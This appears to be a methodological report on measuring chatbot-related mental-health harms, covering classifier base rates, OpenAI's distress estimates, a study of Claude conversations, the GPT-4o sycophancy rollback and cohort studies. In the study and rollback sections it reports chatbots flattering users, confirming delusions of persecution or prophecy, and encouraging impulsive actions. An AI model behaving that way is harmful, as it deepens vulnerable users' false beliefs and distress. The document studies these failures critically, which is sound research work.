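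Classifier errors matter a lot when the event being measured is rare. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a sample of a million (0.1%) mention a plan for suicide, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 10,890 conversations, of which only 900 mention such a plan.

| Invented example | Real cases | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
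| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

Only 8% of the flagged conversations are real cases. If the company published the share it flagged, it would report 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate. It can correct for this if it knows how often the classifier is wrong:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{f - \alpha}{s - \alpha}$$

Here $f$ is the share of conversations flagged, $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate and $s$ is the share of real cases caught. In the example, this gives (0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.1%. If the company believed the false-alarm rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, its estimate would double to 0.2%. To measure the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to read nearly 40,000 harmless conversations.

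People can read a sample of the flagged conversations and count the real cases. Missed cases are harder to find, because only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations is one.

An audit of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, shows how much the choice of denominator matters. *Beyond Simulations*, published by Ash's maker, Slingshot, covers 20,000 real conversations, and Insel describes the audit's steps in *Chatbot Safety*. A language model flagged 800 conversations as high-risk for suicide or self-harm, of which Ash's own safety classifier had already caught 456. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and found 80 more high-risk conversations. Ash had responded appropriately in 77 of these and failed to do so in three.

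*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. Those three failures are 3.8% of the high-risk conversations that Ash's classifier missed, and 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations. None of these figures includes cases that the language model failed to flag. Clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random, which could reveal common failures. But if 1 conversation in 1,000 contained a missed crisis, a sample of 600 would have a 55% chance of including none.

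### Signs of distress among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two into numbers of people, and the third can be converted using the same total of about 800 million weekly users.

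| Possible sign | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that these cases are hard to detect and that its estimates might change substantially as its methods improved. It doesn't appear to have published new estimates since. With a billion weekly users, the same rates would mean 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

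A weekly figure is also a poor guide to the yearly total. If 1.2 million people showed suicidal signs every week, the total for the year would be between 1.2 million (the same people every week) and 62 million (different people each week).

The announcement also allows a rare comparison between test results and real use. After retraining GPT-5 to respond better to distress, OpenAI estimated how much undesired replies fell in both difficult test conversations and actual traffic.

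| Area | Undesired replies on the test, before and after | Fall on the test | Fall in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The tests correctly predicted an improvement in all three areas but overstated it in two. The overstatement is unsurprising because OpenAI built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly, as its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains. The real-use figures also depend on judgements about what counts as a good reply, and OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

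OpenAI didn't publish the rate of undesired replies in real use before the change, so readers can't work out how many people still receive them. If 10% of the 1.2 million people with suicidal signs had been getting an undesired reply each week, a 65% cut would leave 42,000 still getting one. If only 1% had been, it would leave 4,200.

### Distress and harm

These figures count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT. Many of them would have been distressed even if they hadn't used it. Masley (2025) made this base-rate argument in *Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense*, a few months before OpenAI released its estimates.

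Masley, who identifies as a critic of AI, roughly estimated that 18 million people, or 1 in 444, are especially prone to religious delusions. At that rate, a billion weekly chatbot users would include about 2.25 million such people. News stories suggested that perhaps 10,000 people believed a chatbot was God, or 1 user in 100,000. Masley thought that any product with a billion users would produce numbers like this, and that reports had increased in April and May 2025 partly because ChatGPT's user base had doubled around then.

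The same approach works for OpenAI's figures. According to Masley's sources, about 64 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical, about 6.4 million of them would have one of these disorders. The 560,000 who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week are less than a tenth of that number, so their existence is not evidence that ChatGPT makes people ill.

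It isn't evidence that ChatGPT is harmless, either. Most people with these disorders aren't having an emergency in any given week, and nobody knows how many of the 560,000 would have had one without the chatbot. Some people may also become ill for the first time. *In search of AI psychosis*, by lennxa, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that AI pushes between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 people into psychosis each year, depending on how strictly one defines it. Alexander based this on 4,156 survey responses about friends and family, so it relies on laypeople's judgements of both the illness and its cause.

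Even if chatbots caused no new cases, a provider could still make existing distress worse or better. Insel, a psychiatrist who used to lead the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out that some people in therapy also die by suicide, and that what matters is whether chatbots make things better or worse. The change in harm among distressed users is

$$\Delta H = N \times (r_1 - r_0)$$

where $N$ is the number of distressed users, $r_1$ is their risk of harm with the chatbot and $r_0$ is their risk without it. If the chatbot changed the risk by 1 in 1,000 for each of 1.2 million people, it would harm or protect 1,200 of them. OpenAI's figures give an estimate of $N$ but neither of the risks, so anyone who builds an estimate of self-harm on them has to assume the difference.

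Masley also argues that safeguards strict enough to prevent every delusion would make chatbots worse for everyone else. This is a real drawback, but mainly of heavy restrictions. Other users lose very little when a model stops agreeing with a frightened user's claims about being followed.

Masley also argues that a user has to push ChatGPT hard to make it endorse a crazy idea, and that anyone who does so is already detached from reality. Evidence from another chatbot weakens this argument.

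### Conversations that may weaken users' judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million randomly sampled conversations that people had with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. Two of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" and divided it into three kinds:

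- reality distortion, where the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion;
- value judgement distortion, where the user hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person;
- action distortion, where the user leaves important personal decisions or actions to the AI.

A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining 110,233 conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, value judgement distortion is mild if a user occasionally asks Claude's opinion on a moral question and severe if the user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance.

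Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three severe categories, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each occurred at a rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. About 1 conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users.

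In some of the severe cases, Claude told people that they were being stalked or that they were prophets, with words such as "CONFIRMED". The most common mechanism was agreeing with what the user already believed, which most users actively sought. This supports Masley's point that the trouble often starts with the user. But users generally got this agreement by asking for reassurance, not by tricking the model. In most of these conversations, the potential for distortion grew as the conversation went on.

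The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some people sent romantic messages Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because most people who adopted a false belief didn't recognize it as false, and others may never have returned to tell Claude what happened.

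The narrow confidence intervals on the severe rates cover only sampling error, so the rates are less certain than they look. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of those that passed the first screen. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating to even 0.5% of the conversations that passed, about half of the 1,140 would be mistakes. The researchers checked its ratings against human labels for only 50 conversations, too few to measure such a small error rate. Opus matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time, so many of the mistakes would probably be moderate cases rather than harmless ones. In a separate check, the first screen wrongly removed about 12% of moderate and severe cases, which would make the rates too low.

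A classifier meant to find users who treated Claude as their master also mistakenly flagged users who made Claude call them "Master".

Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics couldn't explain the whole increase, because the rate also rose within the riskiest topics.

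The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. As models improved, users may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to complain about, which would make disturbing conversations a larger share of the rated ones.

### Heavy users and risky topics

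Whether heavy users account for most of the harm depends on the crossover condition, and no company appears to have published the figures needed to check it.

Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). How concentrated their use is depends on how often the long sessions happen. If 2% of teenagers had a three-hour session every day and the average for all teenagers was 15 minutes, those sessions would make up 24% of the time teenagers spend on ChatGPT, compared with less than 1% if they had one a month.

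An average can also hide extreme cases. Transformer describes a 47-year-old man who spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, over 14 hours a day, and came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. A psychiatrist who read the transcripts saw signs of a manic episode. Mania can keep people awake and talking, so the long hours could be a symptom of the episode, a cause of it, or both.

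OpenAI's estimates for adults and teenagers together don't settle the question either. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users and in 0.01% of messages. If these users each sent as many messages as the average user, about one in seven of their messages would show such signs. If they sent ten times as many, about one in 70 would.

The evidence is better on which topics carry the most risk. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of use. Even at 1%, software would contribute only 4 cases per 1,000 conversations overall. Relationship conversations would contribute more than software if they made up over 5% of use. A developer could therefore reach many risky conversations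 by changing how a model gives personal advice, without affecting programmers.

Many of the severe cases were long conversations. Those in which Claude confirmed that someone was being persecuted typically ran 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and those with severe dependence ran from 40 to over 300. But longer conversations also give a classifier more chances to find something wrong. Because the researchers examined each conversation separately, they couldn't tell whether 76,000 severe conversations would come from 76,000 people or from 7,600 people with ten each.

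### The GPT-4o update

Users in the feedback data gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A developer that trains on such ratings could therefore make a model more popular but worse for its users. OpenAI had already run into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

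OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The update did well on automated tests of its abilities and behaviour. OpenAI's safety tests, which could block a release, focused on malicious users and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The small number of users who were given the update seemed to like it.

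The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talked to the model before release. They thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions.

A larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because it would only have measured the same thing more precisely. The trials of repeated use suggest that people can enjoy being agreed with even when it is bad for them. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

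OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Monitoring real use therefore revealed within days a problem that every formal test had missed, which is a strong argument for monitoring. But this change was so obvious that many users noticed it. If a model became slightly more agreeable with each update, users might never react in the same way. Monitoring also detects a problem only after people have been exposed to it, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's accounts don't estimate how many people the update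 harmed.

OpenAI said that problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality could in future block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, to add tests for sycophancy and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Most of these changes still involve judging a model's replies, but the volunteers could show more about how people change over time if OpenAI followed them for long enough.

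### Outside the records

A company's records usually end when the user closes the app. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died. In a weekly count of active users, someone who dies looks the same as someone who recovers and no longer needs the chatbot. To tell them apart, researchers would have to link chat records to health or death records, which would require consent and strong privacy protection.

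The figures can also look better because people leave. Suppose that 1,500 of a chatbot's million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. The company introduces stricter refusals, and 500 of the 1,500 move to a less careful rival. The rate falls from 0.15% to 0.10%, even though nobody is less distressed and some people may be in more danger. The company's records can show that 500 accounts are no longer active, but not where their owners went.

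Outside researchers see only what companies choose to share. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, a research group, anonymized information about how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health. Transluce used this information to make its tests more realistic, but the 50,000 conversations it then ran were with simulated users. Authorities can demand more, and *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that several US states have subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation into user safety.

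Companies may not fully know what is in their own records. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a very small team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review.

A dispute over the teen version of ChatGPT, which is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations, shows why access to usage records matters. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alerts arrived. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters story, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough,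 and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered an alert. OpenAI could help settle the dispute by publishing how many real conversations should have triggered an alert, how many did, and how long parents waited.

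## Surveys and cohort studies of users

A company's records cover only people who use its product. OpenAI can count the ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning, but it can't tell whether such signs are more or less common among people who have never used ChatGPT. Researchers can make that comparison by surveying a representative sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. The sample includes non-users, and its percentages apply to a population of known size.

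About one in eight American adolescents and young adults turn to chatbots for help when they feel sad, angry or nervous, according to the first nationally representative estimate (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025). The practice is most common at ages 18 to 21. No single company could have produced this figure, because many people use several chatbots and each company has data only on its own.

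### Ambient and personal exposure

Parikh and colleagues compare research based on platform data to a study of smoking that uses only data from people who buy cigarettes. Such a study might show which smokers fall ill, but not how much illness smoking adds, and it would miss people who breathe secondhand smoke.

The distinction between ambient and personal exposure to AI comes from research on air pollution. Ambient exposure is the concentration of a pollutant in a city's air, and personal exposure is the amount one resident takes in, which depends on their habits and where they spend their time. For AI, ambient exposure is to the algorithms people encounter in institutions and feeds, and personal exposure is to the tools they choose to use.

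Researchers can study ambient exposure by comparing institutions or countries, or one place before and after a policy change. They can study personal exposure by following a cohort, a group of people measured repeatedly over time. The line between the two kinds of exposure isn't always clear. For example, someone who scrolls through health posts has chosen to look at them but hasn't chosen which ones the algorithm shows.

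Parikh and colleagues want surveys to measure five things about each person:

- access to devices and the internet;
- which AI tools the person uses;
- how often and how long they use them;
- what they use them for;
- how much they depend on them.

Researchers need to record what people use chatbots for as well as how long they use them. Otherwise, they can't distinguish a teenager who does algebra with a chatbot for an hour a day from one who spends that hour confiding in a companion. They also need to record the rules that apply to each tool and the properties of the model behind it, since products that look the same can behave very differently.

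The paper illustrates some of these differences with a representative 2025 survey of 1,163 American adults, 57% of whom used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Health-related use had a different pattern, with 30% of Black adults, 16% of White adults and 9% of Hispanic adults reporting it, though the samples for these groups were small. Black Americans may therefore be more affected by health advice from AI, whether it is harmful or helpful.

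The survey was too small to detect rare harms, and it didn't measure health. Parikh and colleagues write that no nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes.

### A study of chatbots and new depression in teenagers

Parikh and colleagues sketch a cohort study of whether sustained chatbot use causes depression in adolescents. It would work as follows:

1. Researchers recruit people aged 13 to 17 who have never had a diagnosis of depression, so that any case they find is new.
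2. They measure chatbot use over 12 months with both questionnaires and app logs, because people misjudge how much time they spend on their phones.
3. They count a new case when a participant gets a clinical diagnosis or scores at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a depression questionnaire for adolescents.
4. They record likely confounders, which are things that affect both chatbot use and depression. The sketch lists mental health at the start, family income and status, social media use, and relationships with peers.
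5. They estimate the effect with methods that allow chatbot use to rise and fall during the year.

Confounders can create an association where there is no effect. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 teenagers are lonely. Lonely teenagers have a 15% chance of becoming depressed within the year and the others have a 5% chance, whether or not they use chatbots. But 60% of the lonely teenagers use a chatbot daily, compared with 20% of the others.

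| Invented example | Daily users | New depression | Other teenagers | New depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 1,200 | 180 (15%) | 800 | 120 (15%) |
| Not lonely | 1,600 | 80 (5%) | 6,400 | 320 (5%) |
| Total | 2,800 | 260 (9.3%) | 7,200 | 440 (6.1%) |

In this example, daily users seem to have 1.5 times the risk even though chatbots have no effect. Comparing lonely users with lonely non-users removes the false effect, but only if researchers measure loneliness well. If their questionnaire missed half of the lonely teenagers, daily users among those recorded as "not lonely" would still seem to have 1.4 times the risk.

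Loneliness can also change during the study. Suppose that using a chatbot in spring makes a teenager lonelier by summer, and that this loneliness leads to more chatbot use in autumn. If researchers compare only teenagers who were equally lonely in summer, their estimate leaves out some of the harm from chatbot use in spring. If they ignore loneliness in summer, they mistake loneliness that led to the autumn use for a result of that use.

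Parikh and colleagues suggest methods designed for this problem, such as marginal structural models. In their simplest form, these give each participant a weight at each stage:

$$w = \frac{1}{P(\text{the exposure they had} \mid \text{their history so far})}$$

In the example, a lonely daily user gets a weight of 1/0.6, or 1.67, and a lonely non-user gets 1/0.4, or 2.5. After weighting, both groups have the same proportion of lonely teenagers and a 7% risk of depression. The method corrects only for confounders that the researchers measured.

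Excluding teenagers with a diagnosis doesn't rule out reverse causation, where the illness leads to the exposure. A teenager may start to feel low in March, confide in a chatbot in April and receive a diagnosis in June. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites a large longitudinal study in which depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI, partly because people were looking for company or escape.

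The chatbot may also change between questionnaires, and friends' use may affect non-users. Even perfect measurements of each teenager would not solve these problems.

### Surveys taken once

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) comes close to being the national survey that Parikh and colleagues found was missing. The researchers analysed answers from 20,847 people in spring 2025. Participants had volunteered for online panels, so the sample wasn't random, but the researchers weighted the answers to match the national population.

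Among people who used AI daily, 32.0% had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, income, education and similar factors, daily users had 29% higher odds of such symptoms (95% confidence interval 15% to 46%). Adjusting for social media use made no difference. Depression was associated with personal use but not with use for work or school.

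The link with personal use is equally consistent with confiding in AI doing harm and with depressed people looking for someone to talk to. On a 27-point scale of depression symptoms, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, while those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If harm grew steadily with use, the more frequent users should have scored higher than the once-a-day users, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out that pattern. Perlis and colleagues say that their results can't show whether AI use causes depression, depression leads to AI use, or neither.

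Even so, the survey gives a rough upper limit, which company data couldn't. Only a tenth of adults used AI daily, so if daily use caused the entire difference between 32.0% and 25.9%, it would account for about 2.4% of all cases. That would still be about 6,000 of every million adults.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers a much narrower group, 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 also donated their chats, totaling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages.

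A single question about purpose can be unreliable. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their relationship with a chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Among participants who donated chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a classifier labelled as companionship.

People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. Those who did so scored 0.48 lower on the measure of wellbeing than other participants who used chatbots with the same intensity (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). More intense use in general was associated with higher wellbeing.

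The researchers report that the gap in wellbeing between companionship users and other users was wider among heavy users. Wellbeing rose by 0.30 with each step in intensity for other users, but the slope for companionship users was 0.31 lower, which makes it almost flat. Heavy companionship users were therefore about as well off as light ones, so the coefficients don't show that heavier companionship use goes with lower wellbeing.

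The pattern was clearer for self-disclosure, as companionship users who revealed more about themselves had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues note that this may be because people in distress have more distress to reveal, and 18.0% of the high-disclosure conversations involved suicidal thoughts. Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), says that opening up "made some people feel not better but worse", but a survey taken once can't show that anyone's feelings changed.

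### Following the same people

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Intense use at the start predicted more companionship use and more self-disclosure a year later, even after adjusting for initial levels of both. People may therefore come to use chatbots for companionship without having sought it.

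How people used chatbots at the start had no clear direct association with their wellbeing a year later. Instead, the researchers found an indirect path through time spent with other people. At the second survey, people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation (SD) more intense spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person. Each extra SD of time with others went with about 0.14 SD higher wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association:

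$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

This is a fifth of the size of the change in loneliness among people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks, although the outcomes differ. Chatbots also may not have caused it. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, at the same time as wellbeing and current chatbot use. Someone who moved to a new city between the surveys might have fewer people to see, lower wellbeing and more time for Character.AI, which would produce the same numbers even if the chatbot had no effect.

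The loss of 62.9% of the participants makes the result even less certain. Most of those who dropped out had left the website used for recruitment. People who had used chatbots intensely or had high wellbeing were less likely to return, so many of the heavy users who were doing well were missing from the second survey. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for this, but it can't account for reasons for dropping out that they didn't measure.

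More frequent surveys can help show which change came first. Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people took part at least once and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

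A simplified version of the reasoning uses two equations, where $L_t$ is a person's loneliness in one survey and $C_t$ is their social use of chatbots:

$$L_{t+1} = a\,L_t + b\,C_t + \text{error}$$

$$C_{t+1} = c\,C_t + d\,L_t + \text{error}$$

The coefficient $d$ is above zero if lonely people turn to chatbots, and $b$ is above zero if chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn found evidence for both when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use four months later, but chatbot use no longer significantly predicted a loss of connection.

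In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that a person's overall sense of connection is stable and would change only slowly, whereas feelings of isolation change more easily. Measurement error could also explain it. A single question measures isolation imprecisely, so some people who were already isolated would appear not to be. Their chatbot use would then seem to predict isolation that was there all along, as with the teenagers whose loneliness a questionnaire missed. A broader measure has less of this error.

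The panel is better evidence than a single survey because the chatbot use came before the later isolation. The researchers also asked about events such as breakups and moving house. But something they didn't ask about, such as a worsening illness, could lead first to more chatbot use and then to isolation. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. The evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is stronger because that finding held for both measures.

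### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used a quasi-experiment, which imitates a trial by finding a comparison group for people who chose their own exposure. They identified Reddit users who wrote phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after they first wrote in a Replika community.

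The researchers then estimated each person's propensity score, the probability that they used Replika given their earlier posts, including how often they posted and how lonely, depressed or suicidal their language was. They compared people with similar scores. After matching, there were 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups: 5,849 users of general chatbots such as ChatGPT, 5,657 users of voice assistants, and 6,770 people who hadn't posted about AI assistants.

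The main calculation is a difference in differences:

$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{Replika}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

Comparing changes over time removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as a lifelong tendency to write about sadness. Relative to the three comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts that a classifier labelled as suicidal rose by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, and the share labelled as lonely rose by 0.4 to 0.6 points.

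These estimates are less alarming than they sound, because much of the gap in loneliness seems to come from the comparison groups, whose use of lonely language fell while Replika users' barely changed. Matching could produce this pattern by itself. To find voice-assistant users who seemed as lonely as Replika users, the researchers had to select unusually lonely ones, and some of them were probably only temporarily lonely. Their language would tend to return to normal afterwards, even if Replika had no effect on anyone.

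A post's subject may also skew the results. The classifiers learned to recognise loneliness and suicidal thoughts from the words in Reddit communities about them, and someone explaining why they downloaded a companion app may use many of the same words. Matching on old posts also can't detect a divorce that happened the week before someone joined. The design handles stable differences between people better than a single survey does, but it can't separate the effect of Replika from that of whatever led someone to try it.

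### Clinical records and help-seeking

Studies of medical records rely on clinicians' judgement instead of a classifier. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 patients, most often by strengthening delusions. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

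Thirty-eight patients in 54,000 is about 1 in 1,400, but this isn't the rate of harm, because clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the research, expects that many cases went unrecorded. He also attributes part of the rise in such notes to growing awareness among staff. We can't tell from the records how the 38 patients would have fared without a chatbot.

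An American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, found that interactions that worsened psychosis were most common among patients in their first episode. People may be especially vulnerable early in the illness, but first-episode patients may also be younger and use chatbots more, or their doctors may ask them more questions. The researchers estimate a prevalence of 0.013% among patients with a recorded diagnosis of psychosis and say this agrees with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania. The similarity means little because the study counted patients, while OpenAI counted messages and weekly users.

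Surveys of people who seek help find both benefits and harms. Varadarajan (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Benefits were common across the group, but people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported more reliance on AI and more replies that encouraged harm. In a survey of 3,466 American adolescents cited in the review of adolescent mental health, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That rate is far higher than any in company records, but it depends on how teenagers understood the question, and it doesn't show how many hurt themselves as a result.

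The strongest claim of benefit comes from a study of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 American adults who had at least moderate depression or anxiety when they began using Ash. Within ten weeks, symptoms of depression fell by 0.93 SD and anxiety by 0.79 SD, and participants were less lonely. Several of the researchers work for Slingshot, the company that makes Ash.

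Those are large improvements, but everyone in the study used the chatbot, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst. Suppose that people with an average depression score of 15 enrol, and that scores ten weeks apart have a correlation of 0.7. In a population with an average of 6.4, as in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, their expected score ten weeks later is

$$6.4 + 0.7 \times (15 - 6.4) \approx 12.4$$

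They would improve by 2.6 points without any treatment. Hull and colleagues also found greater improvement among people who used the chatbot more. The chatbot may have helped them, or people who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep using it. Selection can as easily make a chatbot look helpful as harmful, and a comparison group of similar people on a waiting list would have helped to separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery.

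## Incident counts set against the amount of use

Public databases of AI incidents share a weakness with the Danish psychiatric records, which is that they include only the harms someone happened to record. Volunteers submit news stories to the AI Incident Database, and editors check them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs another database that collects news automatically. In 2026 the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents and the OECD's had 9,218, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, by Mengesha, Owen and colleagues.

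The number of incidents in such a database is the product of three things:

$$\text{recorded incidents} = \text{use} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share of harms recorded}$$

A count can double for very different reasons, as in this invented example:

| Invented example | Conversations | Harms per million | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
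| More use | 20 million | 100 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| A more harmful system | 10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| More press attention | 10 million | 100 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| A safer system, with more use and attention | 20 million | 40 | 800 | 25% | 200 |

In the last row, total harm has fallen by a fifth even though the database has twice as many incidents.

The share of harms that a database records can change a lot without anyone noticing. A harm enters the database only if someone detects it, recognizes that AI was involved, records it and tells a journalist or another source, and the database then picks up the story and accepts it as an incident. If half of the harms that reach each of these six steps pass it, the database contains 1.6% of all harms. If 60% pass each step, it contains 4.7%, so the count about triples even though the number of harms is the same.

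Some harms are much more likely than others to be reported. A shocking chatbot reply to an American user may go viral within hours, but if a credit-scoring model penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, reporters may never hear about it. The OECD's database can also count one event several times, because its software may treat articles published more than four days apart as separate incidents.

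### One question and two estimates

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate harm per use from the amount of use. An analyst first writes a question with four fixed parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The question takes the form "Among these subjects with this opportunity, how many risk events happen per year?" Fixing these parts prevents the analyst from counting suicides one year and all reports of distressing chatbot conversations the next.

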